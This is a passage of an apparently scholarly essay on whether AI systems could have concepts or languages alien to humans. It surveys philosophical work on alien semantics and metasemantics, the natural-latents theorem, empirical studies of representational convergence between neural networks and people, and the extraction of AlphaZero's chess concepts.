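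The example is less clear than it looks, because Cappelen and Dever say that the program uses linear regression. A factor found this way is a weighted sum of things that people measured, so an analyst could write it down as a formula. A formula is a predicate even if it has ten thousand terms. People would lack only a way of thinking with it, such as being able to see at a glance that a new case falls under it.

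A map-making system could differ from us in its *logical categories*, the kinds of expression that a language puts together. A simple English sentence has a subject that picks out an object and a predicate that describes it, but a map doesn't need to have either. Suppose the system can redesign its maps whenever that helps it represent a place better. It might drop the projections that people find natural, combine distances, dates and political ties in one layout, and use symbols whose meaning depends on every other symbol on the sheet. People who tried to learn one of these symbols from examples would not know what they were collecting examples of.

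An even stranger possibility is that a machine's sentences have no *truth conditions*, meaning that nothing about the world could make them true. Cappelen and Dever suggest that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, might have used English sentences to express constraints on probabilities, if it meant anything by them. For example, a weather system could print "It will rain" when the whole content of its output was an instruction to treat rain as at least twice as likely as snow. That instruction is neither true nor false, though it might be wise or foolish to follow it.

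Human language may already contain something similar. "Ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, and expressivist philosophers think that "Murder is wrong" similarly expresses an attitude to murder. Eklund would find a sentence more alien if it described the world, as "Snow is white" does, but had no truth conditions. He suggests that its meaning might instead depend on what would prove it.

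### Strange on the surface

Eklund reserves "alien" for differences of structure, so only the map-maker's symbols and the sentences without truth conditions qualify. Cappelen and Dever use the word more broadly, which is harmless, but Eklund's distinction is useful. If we lack a predicate, we know what we are missing and can start looking for it, whereas with an unfamiliar logical category we may not know what would count as finding it.

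A language can also look much stranger than it is. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, a short essay published by IAI, Eklund describes a language from a Jorge Luis Borges story in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". The language relies mostly on verbs, which are already familiar from English.

The philosopher Peter Sullivan, developing an idea of Frank Ramsey's, offered a harder case. He suggested that sentences made up entirely of expressions of one type, such as "Socrates Plato" or "mortal senile wise", would belong to a thought altogether alien to us. English has no such sentences, but Eklund answers that we could easily adopt rules for them. Two names in a row could mean that the first thing is identical to the second, and a string of predicates could mean that something has all those properties. "Socrates Plato" would then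 be a false but ordinary claim.

Eklund's reply shows that a language of this type needn't be alien, but it leaves open whether one could be. Agustín Rayo has described strings of symbols, all of one category, that correspond to sets of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. Eklund doubts such examples for two reasons. Pairing strings with sets of worlds is easy, so it isn't clear that the strings represent anything. Even if they do, the language's underlying structure might still be familiar.

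One way to settle the second doubt is to ask what goes on in speakers' minds when they use the language. If a speaker who hears "Socrates Plato" always thinks that Socrates *is* Plato, the difference is only on the surface. Eklund isn't sure he accepts this test. Other philosophers might treat surface differences as decisive, or start with a theory of what sentences express and rule out any language that doesn't fit it.

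The test also allows for the reverse case, in which sentences that look like ordinary English have an unfamiliar structure. Noam Chomsky holds that people learn language partly through inborn structures that serve language alone. Language models have no such structures and learn from text by general methods, so their sentences may look like ours but be structured differently. Eklund offers this as speculation and gives a good reason to doubt it. Only some strings of words are grammatical in what the models write, and the familiar differences between kinds of expression explain which ones are. He sees less reason to expect a familiar structure in a language that machines developed for themselves.

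Eklund believes that alien languages are possible mainly because he sees no good reason to think they aren't. Davidson held that we can't understand how any sentence works without understanding predication, and Lewis wrote that semantics must deal with truth conditions. Eklund thinks both were generalising from the languages they knew. He may be right, but that would only remove an objection to alien languages, and by his own account every example so far may be open to doubt.

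### Neurons that respond to truth, skin and sun

When Cappelen and Dever reused their paper as a chapter of *Going Whole Hog*, they added evidence from inside a language model. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what activates each of several hundred thousand artificial neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Some descriptions fitted well. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", although it also responded to "police". Another seemed to be related to truth, skin or sun.

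Cappelen and Dever think this neuron might stand for a mildly grue-like mixture, which people could put into words, or for something people can't think at all. Only a small share of the neurons received descriptions that covered much of their behaviour. Bills and colleagues themselves suggested that a model might have concepts that people have no words for, such as statistical patterns useful for predicting text.

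This is weak evidence, and Cappelen and Dever say that it doesn't straightforwardly show alien content. GPT-4 may have been bad at describing neurons. A single neuron may also be the wrong thing to describe. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a model could represent one familiar concept with a combination of neurons, each of which also belongs to other combinations. Asking what the truth-skin-sun neuron means would then be like asking what the letter "s" means in "skin" and "sun".

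The new chapter fits awkwardly with the rest of the book. It repeats the earlier paper's remark that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires, but according to the Whole Hog Thesis, ChatGPT has them. Cappelen and Dever's more important reason for thinking that Davidson's radical interpretation may not work on such a system was that it might have no beliefs or desires to interpret. If the thesis is right, they lose that reason.

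Cappelen and Dever end their book by urging philosophers to study current language models as a "new philosophical species". They argue that invented aliens tend to resemble their inventors. Talking lions in stories have the same worries as people, and the aliens in *Star Trek* are people with ridged foreheads. A real system can surprise us in ways a thought experiment can't. They add that philosophers should hurry, because later systems may become more like us and we more like them.

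### The rock that says it is snowing

A machine's states might have unfamiliar content, and the facts that give them their content might be unfamiliar too. Cappelen and Dever call the second possibility *alien metasemantics*, and they point out that a machine could have it while meaning exactly what we mean.

They first argue that even human metasemantics could have been different. When we say "Aristotle", we refer to the man at the start of a long chain of uses of the name, even if few of our beliefs about him are true. This is partly because of how we treat names, and other people might instead use "Aristotle" for whoever best fitted their description. Eklund replies that some connection with the surroundings could still be necessary for any thinker, with only the details varying between communities.

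For a machine, the details could vary greatly. GPT-3 learned much of its English from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what GPT-3 meant by "snow is white" might depend on how the archive extracted and stored its text. Extraction and storage seem irrelevant to meaning, and if they can affect it, it is hard to rule out anything else.

They illustrate the difficulty with a conversation about a pet rock. Alex claims that his rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, follows no conventions and belongs to no chain of uses. Alex answers that those are human ways of having content. In rocks, he says, content depends on where the quartz crystals are, and this rock has a cluster on its upper left.

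Cappelen and Dever answer Alex with an example from economics. People who have no money, banks or jobs could still have a recession if their bartering collapsed, because a recession is a kind of slowdown in economic activity, but they would not be in a recession just because they all needed haircuts. So if we know what kind of thing something is, we can recognise an unfamiliar basis for it. If content consists of truth conditions, then whatever gives a state its content must help explain why the state is true in some situations and false in others, which the position of some crystals does not do.

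But Alex may say that the rock's content has no truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever then ask what content is *for*. We use names to pass on information about people and things we know imperfectly. A chain of uses suits this purpose better than a description, because it lets us keep talking about Aristotle while we correct our mistakes about him. They think this is why the chain determines what a name refers to, and they call an explanation at this level *meta-metasemantics*.

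They apply it to an imaginary system that guides the world economy. Someone proposes that the system's outputs stand for probability distributions over sets of strategies in certain games. The evidence is that the system plays such games internally and against other systems, and that stock indices react to its outputs in certain ways. Cappelen and Dever argue that these distributions count as content because content lets us assess what a person does and how she moves from one thought to another. We can also assess the economic system, unlike the rock, by how well it guides the economy and organises itself to spot opportunities. The proposed contents make the best sense of that assessment.

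This is a good answer to Alex, but the economic system is a doubtful example of autonomous meaning. People built it to guide their economy and judge it by how well it does so. Its meaning, however strange, might therefore be derived, like the vending machine's.

### Turtles all the way up

Some machines might have nothing much like action or the weighing of evidence, and content might play a different role for them. In that case, Cappelen and Dever propose going up another level and asking why action and evidence matter. They see no limit in principle to how many times this might be necessary, and they admit that the thought is dizzying.

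Eklund thinks this regress shows a mistake. Suppose something makes our words mean what they do, something else makes that the thing that fixes their meaning, and so on without end. Then every fact about meaning depends on an infinite series of further facts. Many philosophers think no such series is possible, and even those who accept some infinite series have reason to doubt this one.

Eklund proposes a simpler picture. A specific metasemantic theory explains how expressions get their meaning in one language, and a general theory covers every possible language. The general theory generalizes the specific one, as "metals expand when heated" generalizes "iron expands when heated", and is not a higher-level theory that makes the specific one true. For example, Timothy Williamson has proposed that the correct interpretation of someone is the one that credits her with the most knowledge. Cappelen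 and Dever treat this as a principle about which metasemantic theory is correct, but Eklund sees no reason not to treat it as a very general metasemantic theory. He adds that the Swampman example had already shown the need for a general theory, without any appeal to AI.

In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever consider a single theory that allows for differences between languages, and they wonder whether the choice is much more than a matter of terminology. It seems to be more than that in the case of the pet rock. As long as there is always another level, Alex can say that content plays a special role in the life of rocks, and that this role is important for a special rock-like reason. A single theory would give Beth a condition that anything with content has to meet, and it would also limit how alien metasemantics could be. Philosophers have not agreed on what that condition is.

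### Finding a near equivalent

If a machine has content that people lack, translation is impossible because no human expression has the same content. Cappelen and Dever describe two alternatives. The first, which they call *bridging*, is finding human content related closely enough to the machine's to be useful.

Similar meanings are sometimes enough for communication. Gottlob Frege thought two people rarely attach exactly the same sense to a name but can communicate if their senses are alike. In other cases, one content includes only part of another. A description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows, and a human sentence might likewise capture some of the content of a machine's output. The machine's content could also be less detailed than ours, like a sketch of something we can describe in full.

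"Ouch" illustrates a bridge between contents that don't overlap. Someone who used language only to describe things could not translate it, but she could treat it as if it meant "I am in pain". She would respond sensibly most of the time, even though a cry isn't a report. Cappelen and Dever give a similar treatment to Lewis's view that the content of "I am hungry" is the property of being hungry, which speakers ascribe to themselves. When Ana says the sentence, a philosopher who thinks that all contents are true or false can pair her use of it with the claim that Ana is hungry.

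These bridges are easy to build because people on both sides use content in the same ways, such as to explain what others do and to change their minds. To build a bridge to a machine, we would first have to know what its content does for it. That depends on the same inquiry into what content does that was meant to deal with the pet rock.

### Gloobish

The other option is *integration*, in which people adopt the machine's concept. Suppose a red light flashes whenever the data-mining program detects its mysterious factor, and people introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever has that factor. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two things these people could be doing.

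In *semantic deference*, the machine is part of the word's meaning, so calling something "gloobish" means saying that it has whatever makes the program's light flash. In *metasemantic deference*, the machine fixes the word's meaning without being part of it, so if property P is what makes the light flash, "gloobish" means P.

The difference would show if engineers rewired the light to flash when the coffee was ready. With semantic deference, fresh coffee would be gloobish. With metasemantic deference, the word would still mean P, so fresh coffee wouldn't be gloobish, and children could learn to use the word without ever hearing about the machine.

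Semantic deference is easy but achieves little. Someone who knows no Greek could declare that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, but she would be no closer to understanding Homer. Metasemantic deference would bring the machine's concept into human language if it worked, but Cappelen and Dever aren't sure it would. We defer to experts partly because we think they know more than we do, and a machine may know nothing. Even if people can acquire meanings from one another by deferring, they may not be able to acquire a machine's meanings that way. If the machine's meanings came from causal contact with other users, spending time with it might be enough. If they came from conventions of trust and truthfulness, people might be unable to join in, because the machine might be incapable of such conventions.

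The machine's outputs may also have no meaning for people to adopt. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs would need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meanings, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. But people could introduce "gloobish" even if the flashing light meant nothing. Chemists could have introduced the word "acid" for whatever turns litmus paper red, even though litmus has no concepts. They would only have needed the paper to respond to a real property.

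A word introduced this way may refer to the right property even if its users have little idea what that property is. To grasp the concept, they would have to learn to recognise gloobish things and reason about them without watching the light, much as chess grandmasters have learned concepts taken from the game-playing program AlphaZero.

### What a person could understand directly

*How to Speak an Alien Language* (Richardson 2026), a reply to Eklund's 2024 book *Alien Structure*, also centres on a word that refers to the right thing without giving its users much understanding. Richardson considers angels who use the word "flurg" for something that fits none of our logical categories. We could say, "Let F refer to whatever the angels refer to by 'flurg'." Eklund calls this piggybacking. He accepts that F might refer to the right thing, but denies that it would represent that thing the way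 the angels do. Similarly, if we agreed to let the letter "A" mean the same as "Socrates is wise", it would be true in the same circumstances but would not display an object and a property, as the original sentence does.

Richardson replies that "A" can display them perfectly well. Let the crossbar stand for Socrates, the upside-down V for being wise, and the fact that they are joined for his being wise. The letter then has the structure of the sentence. Mathematicians call a mapping *h* that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism:

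h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b).

Here ∗ joins parts of the letter, and ∘ joins a name and a predicate. The equation means that we get the same result whether we join the parts and then translate the whole, or translate the parts and then join them. Richardson proposes that we could likewise stipulate that F has whatever structure matters in "flurg".

He admits that nobody could write out the mapping for a truly alien word, since that would mean describing its structure in our terms. He also admits that such a stipulation may be impossible in practice, but he only needs it to be possible in principle. Even so, F looks a lot like "iliadic", because declaring that a word has an angelic structure doesn't help anyone think thoughts with that structure.

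Richardson agrees that something would be missing, but he thinks the speakers would lack it, not their language. Someone understands an utterance *indirectly* if she knows that it means a certain thing, and *directly* if she believes or at least entertains what it means. People could understand "flurg" indirectly, but they might need mental abilities they lack to understand it directly. Richardson therefore calls a language alien if directly understanding all of it requires mental resources that familiar languages don't call for, or a fundamentally different use of familiar ones. A feature of reality is alien if representing it requires mental resources that aren't needed to understand familiar languages.

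On this definition, people may be able to speak some alien languages. Richardson imagines one that its users can understand only by forming mental pictures. Most people can form them, but if they don't need them to understand English, the imagined language is alien. Length alone doesn't make a language alien, because someone who understands "and" has the resources for a sentence with a million clauses, even if she would never finish it. By the same reasoning, a regression formula with ten thousand terms isn't alien, which agrees with Eklund's verdict on unfamiliar predicates.

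Richardson writes about angels and extraterrestrials, but his definition of an alien language also applies to language models. The definition depends on what a language requires of anyone who understands it, not on how a particular speaker processes it. So even if a model produces English by methods that no human brain uses, its English is not an alien language unless understanding it requires something that understanding ordinary English doesn't.

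## Whether machine concepts converge on human ones

Languages that developed far apart nearly all have words for water, hands and the moon. One explanation is that their speakers live in the same world, and some ways of sorting its contents are so useful that almost any thinker will find them. If so, a machine that learned about this world might form many of our concepts. Quine's indeterminacy of translation is a reason for doubt, since two agents could make all the same predictions using quite different concepts.

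### When a concept is sure to translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that rule this out. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model that assigns probabilities to what they might observe. Each model explains the observations by *latent variables*, or latents, which are quantities that nobody observes directly. A doctor who infers measles from a fever and a rash is using a latent. Bob's latents may look nothing like Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

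Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, and call the latent Λ. Wentworth and Lorell need two conditions. *Mediation* means that once you know Λ, the first part tells you nothing more about the second:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that you can work out Λ from either part alone, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is one, or very nearly. In a container of gas at equilibrium, X₁ and X₂ could be the exact states of the molecules in two regions some distance apart. Either state gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once you know the temperature, learning X₁ gives you almost no further information about X₂, so temperature also mediates.

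If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's must determine it:

1. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
2. Bob's latent explains everything that connects X₁ with X₂, so any information the two parts share passes through it.
3. Alice's latent is information that the two parts share, because each part alone reveals it.
4. So Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's.

The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if she can work it out from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so she must be able to work it out from X₂ alone as well. Her latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses only if it is redundant, which makes natural latents the only ones with this guarantee.

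The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob keeps track of every molecule, his model determines the temperature, but Alice can't work out the state of each molecule from her thermometer. Each latent determines the other only when both are natural. So even if every human concept were a natural latent, and a machine had to have all of them in some form, the machine could also have many concepts that people lack.

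Real cases seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also work out how much error the theorem tolerates. For example, suppose Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the batches exactly. The majority result is only roughly redundant, because a nearly fair coin might favour heads in one batch and tails in the other.

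One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. If you know the second batch, your average uncertainty about which side won the first is 0.058 bits. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. A thousand flips pin down the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in real doubt only when the bias is that close to one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits. By the theorem, the uncertainty about the winner once you know the bias is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. An agent who thinks about the coin's bias therefore very nearly has the concept of which side tends to win, even if she has never used it.

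How far this result extends beyond coins and gases depends on its assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the same observations, but a person and a machine with different sensors may not. They must also agree on how to divide the observations into parts. For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant if each part of a photograph shows some of the paint, but not if one part shows only a tyre.

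Natural latents also don't always exist. Two sisters tend to be of similar height because they share genes and a childhood, but nobody can work out those shared causes from one sister's height, so no variable meets both conditions for the two heights. No one knows how many everyday concepts are like temperature and how many are like the shared causes of the sisters' heights.

Wentworth and Lorell add an informal reason to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest summary of one part of the world that loses nothing relevant to another part, so a system with limited room for information has a reason to store it. They also point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that a baby has picked out the likely meanings before she hears the word. But babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, so whether machines also converge has to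 be measured.

### Counting shared neighbours

There were early signs that machine concepts converge on human ones. Researchers who trained programs separately on texts in different languages found that they could rotate one program's arrangement of words onto another's, and then translate words without having seen any translated pairs. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They named it after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, because the hypothesis treats photographs and sentences as different shadows of one world.

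Their main measure is *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. It works like this:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with its caption.
2. Give the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model. Each turns every item into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.
3. For each item, find its ten nearest neighbours on the vision network's map and its ten nearest on the language model's.
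4. Count how many neighbours appear in both lists, divide by ten, and average over all the items.

A score of 1 means that both networks give every item the same neighbours. Unrelated networks score above 0 on average, because some neighbours match by chance. Each of *n* items has *n* − 1 possible neighbours, so if each list holds *k* of them, a neighbour on one list has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of also being on the other. For ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

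*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair, the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The two networks therefore share an average of 1.35 of an item's ten neighbours. That is well above the 0.1 expected by chance, but they still disagree about most neighbours. Huh and colleagues relied less on the level of agreement than on the trend, in which stronger language models tended to agree more with vision networks.

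### What larger models gain by accident

A trend like this could come from the size of the models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways size inflates similarity scores between networks that have nothing in common.

One problem concerns *width*, the number of values a network uses to describe each item. Many studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each pair of items is in one network with how similar it is in the other. When there are few items relative to the width, unrelated networks get a positive score by chance, and that score grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of items. Neighbour overlap mostly avoids this problem because its chance level depends on *k*, the number of neighbours the researcher chooses to compare.

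The other concerns depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two networks with ten layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with forty layers each give 1,600. Even if the scores vary only by chance, the best of 1,600 will usually be higher than the best of 100. Stronger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects bias the results towards the hypothesis.

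Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling. They match the pictures with the wrong captions, repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.14.

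Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the strength of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models got stronger, the networks became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, which says that networks converge on which items are near each other.

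Two papers from the autumn of 2026 dispute the claim that convergence is local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tests a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, the measure links all the items into a single tree with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. All 204 pairs of networks shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. When the distances also had to match, agreement weakened and the advantage of larger models shrank, for both neighbours and trees. The paper concludes that networks share the pattern of relations much more than its geometry.

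The shortest tree may capture less global structure than it seems to, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these links make up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models share, so comparing trees mostly repeats the neighbour test.

Shi and colleagues also question the calibration, because the layers with the highest chance score set its threshold, even if the best match is in other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a rising trend in CKA (a correlation of 0.68 with model size) into a falling one (−0.85), while in the Pythia family it had almost no effect. When they fixed the layers in advance, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. Two of the families have only three model sizes each, so this is weak evidence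 for global convergence, but it reopens the question. Neighbour overlap is also sensitive to method, since in one family a different way of standardising the numbers turned its rising trend at the middle layers into a falling one.

### The same make of car, the same pose

With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a lorry, because the collection contains no other car. Two networks can then agree for lack of alternatives. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the networks' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In their illustration, given enough pictures, the networks make sensible but different matches. The vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about a different car of the same make.

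Some of this fall occurs because the test gets harder as the collection grows. Both Koepke and colleagues and Shi and colleagues point out that agreeing on ten neighbours out of 15 million is much harder than agreeing on ten out of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the overlap stayed steady. But pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still agreed well on ten neighbours in the largest collection, so the harder test can't fully explain why vision and language models disagree.

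Short captions can't explain why vision networks and language models agree only partly. Koepke and colleagues had a model write longer descriptions of each picture, and agreement stopped improving between 100 and 250 words. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, better scores on reasoning tests no longer went with closer agreement with the vision network DINOv2.

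Anyone who says that two networks have "the same" representation therefore has to say what counts as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its defenders specify this, and adds that two networks might match on one set of items and differ on another. There is good evidence that networks agree in sorting cars apart from dogs, but little that they agree on which two cars are most alike.

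Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, ask what kind of training would produce closer agreement. They study networks trained to represent two inputs similarly when the inputs are paired as views of the same thing. They prove that, in an idealised setting, separately trained networks learn the same representation up to a rotation if the pairs connect the same states of the world for pictures as for texts. This setting includes a world with finitely many states and networks that find the best possible solution.

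What the network learns depends on how the pairs are chosen. Two photographs of one kitchen have only the kitchen in common, so the network learns about the kitchen. Two crops of one photograph also share its lighting and camera angle, so the network may learn those, and no caption will match them. Natural latents are similar, in that anything two independent views both reveal is a good candidate for something in the world. Balestriero and LeCun argue that predicting the next word is like training on crops, because the beginning and end of a document share its writer's style as well as its subject.

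They then trained a small text network on pairs of descriptions of the same image. It agreed with DINOv2 as closely as a network trained on the same material to predict the next word, with about 1/42 as many training examples. A version with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while a language model with 72 billion scored 0.154. This supports their view that the type of training matters more than size. Even so, a score of 0.184 on the collection of 1,024 means the networks agree on fewer than two neighbours in ten.

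### Comparing models with people

All these scores compare machines with machines. To compare machines with people, researchers often give both the same task, such as picking the odd one out from a violin, a guitar and a lamp. A person's choice shows which two things she finds most alike.

In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues gave this task to a language model and to a model that also accepts pictures. The 1,854 everyday objects they used make more than a billion possible sets of three, so they collected 4.7 million choices and found a small set of 66 dimensions that predicted them. People could make sense of most of these dimensions, and objects such as animals, foods and vehicles formed clusters much as they do when people choose. The dimensions also helped to predict activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

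People and networks can make similar choices for different reasons. In 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues applied a related method to a vision network trained to name objects in photographs. The dimensions behind people's choices mostly concerned what a thing is, such as whether it is an animal, while the network's more often concerned how things look. A person and a network might both set aside the lamp, the person because it isn't an instrument and the network because it isn't brown and curved. They would then disagree about whether a white electric keyboard belongs with the remaining objects.

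Comparing how typical items are within a category provides a finer test. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Chen Shani and colleagues took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s and compared people's ratings with the internal states of many language models. The models grouped the items into roughly the categories that people use, but in their internal states, an item's closeness to its category's name was only weakly related to how typical people found it. The researchers suggest that models compress their categories more than people do and so lose such fine differences.

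This resembles the result about cars, with agreement on categories and much less within them. The result depends on what is measured, though. A chatbot will readily write that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, so the information is somewhere in the model, even if the distances that Shani and colleagues measured don't reflect it.

In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues asked which features of a concept a model can learn from text. They compared models' ratings of 4,442 words with those of thousands of people. Some scales covered qualities such as pleasantness, some covered the senses, such as how much people experience a thing by smell, and some covered movement, such as how much they use their feet. The models matched people best on the scales that involve neither the senses nor movement, less well on the senses, and least well on movement. Models also trained on images came closer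 to people on the visual scales.

This gives limited support to the view that concepts depend on the body. It shows that a model's concept of dancing differs in some respects from a dancer's. A person who has never been able to walk may also rate the role of the feet differently from most people, yet nobody doubts that she has the concept.

### Convergence or copying

A language model's agreement with people can't independently confirm human concepts, just as a second copy of the morning paper, in Wittgenstein's example, can't confirm the first. The model learned from billions of sentences by writers who already sorted things into categories such as birds, furniture and musical instruments. When it groups a violin with a guitar, it may have inherited the grouping from them.

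Even if a model inherited its concepts from human writing, those concepts may still reflect real divisions in the world, which Plato compared to joints. But the model's agreement with us would add nothing to the evidence we already had for those divisions.

Groupings that depend on human customs can help show whether a model copied its concepts from people. Cooks, for example, class tomatoes with vegetables, although they are botanically fruits. A model that places tomatoes nearer to carrots than to grapes probably learned this from people, because nothing about the plant suggests it. Researchers could collect many such groupings and test whether a model shares them, much as Williams proposed separating the facts about capital cities from the habits of people who write about them.

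In 2023 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many vision networks with people on the odd-one-out task. The networks captured people's grouping of animals and foods fairly well, but did worse with things connected with royalty or sport. A crown and a throne don't look alike, and they go together only because kings and queens use both. A system that learned mainly from how things look would probably miss this connection, which one that learned from text would find easily.

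The results of Xu and colleagues are harder to interpret. People seldom write about how they move their feet, so a model that takes its concepts from text should do badly on movement. But a machine without feet that developed its own concepts would presumably do badly on movement too.

The human concepts that models inherit from their training data also complicate the comparison of vision with language. Koepke and colleagues say the broad match they found is to be expected, given overlapping internet data. DINOv2 learned without captions, but people took the photographs it learned from, and people tend to point cameras at whole objects that interest them. Its developers also selected many of the pictures because they resembled images in collections that people had already sorted into categories.

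Balestriero and LeCun's theorem has a related problem when the views are captions. It assumes that two descriptions of a scene have nothing in common except the scene. But two people describing a street will probably both mention the dog and ignore the drainpipe, so their captions also share a human sense of what is worth mentioning. A network that learns from such pairs will learn human interests along with the layout of streets.

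### Learning without human text

A better test would use machines that learned from the world, or from a simulation of it, with as little human description as possible. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) partly do this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. Their networks receive images and actions from five simulated environments, including a maze, a block that has to be pushed into place, and a piece of rope, and predict the next state. The images first pass through an existing vision network, which stays fixed during training. Li and colleagues tried several vision networks, of which only SigLIP had learned to match pictures with text.

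The similarity between the predicting networks usually dropped early in training and then often rose again. It would have stayed about the same if they had merely passed on the vision networks' output, so learning to predict the same events seems to have pushed them towards similar internal states. Li and colleagues also connected part of one network to part of another through a small adapter, and several of these pairs kept much of the ability to plan.

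The exception is ResNet, a vision network of an older design. The predictor that used it stayed unlike the rest in all five environments. It also performed poorly on most tasks, but too little learning doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than one of the networks that did converge, at 72%. Apparently, two systems can do about equally well at the same task in the same world and still represent that world differently. The others may have converged as much because their designs were similar as because of the world they were predicting.

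Li and colleagues didn't compare their networks with people, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shared states correspond to anything like a human concept of a wall or a rope. One way to find out would be to compare the networks with human brain responses. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a hypothesis that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match those responses. If that held for networks trained without human text, labels or carefully chosen photographs, copying from people would be a much less plausible explanation for the match.

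Convergence among machines wouldn't by itself make their concepts understandable to people, because many models could share a representation that people can't interpret, as *Xeno-Interpretability* points out. A hundred weather networks might all learn to track the same pattern of pressure and humidity because it predicts storms, although no forecaster has ever noticed it. That pattern would be as much a part of the world's structure as temperature is.

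## Concepts and codes that machines have produced

The weather networks and their shared storm pattern are imaginary, but researchers have looked for similar concepts in real systems. They have also studied the signals that machines develop with one another and the text that a model writes before answering. Some of the results sound stranger than they are, so it is worth asking whether each has an ordinary explanation.

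### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games and no advice about good play, and it became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract concepts from it that people lack and to teach them to four of the world's best players. They worked as follows:

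1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, they recorded the network's internal states along the continuation it chose and along some that it rejected.
3. They looked for a vector *v*, with most of its entries at zero, that separates the two:

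v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ is a state on the chosen continuation and z⁻ is the state at the same depth on a rejected one. The vector stands for whatever the chosen continuation had more of.

4. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept clearly, and kept the concept only if this helped it to find the right moves in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
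5. They tested the rest for novelty and removed another 27.1%, which left fewer than two in every hundred.

The novelty test used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, all run through the network. A concept passed if its vector was easier to rebuild from the network's states for AlphaZero's games than from its states for human games. This measures how the network represents human games, and is only weak evidence of what human players know. A concept could pass even if people understand it well, because they seldom reach positions that call for it.

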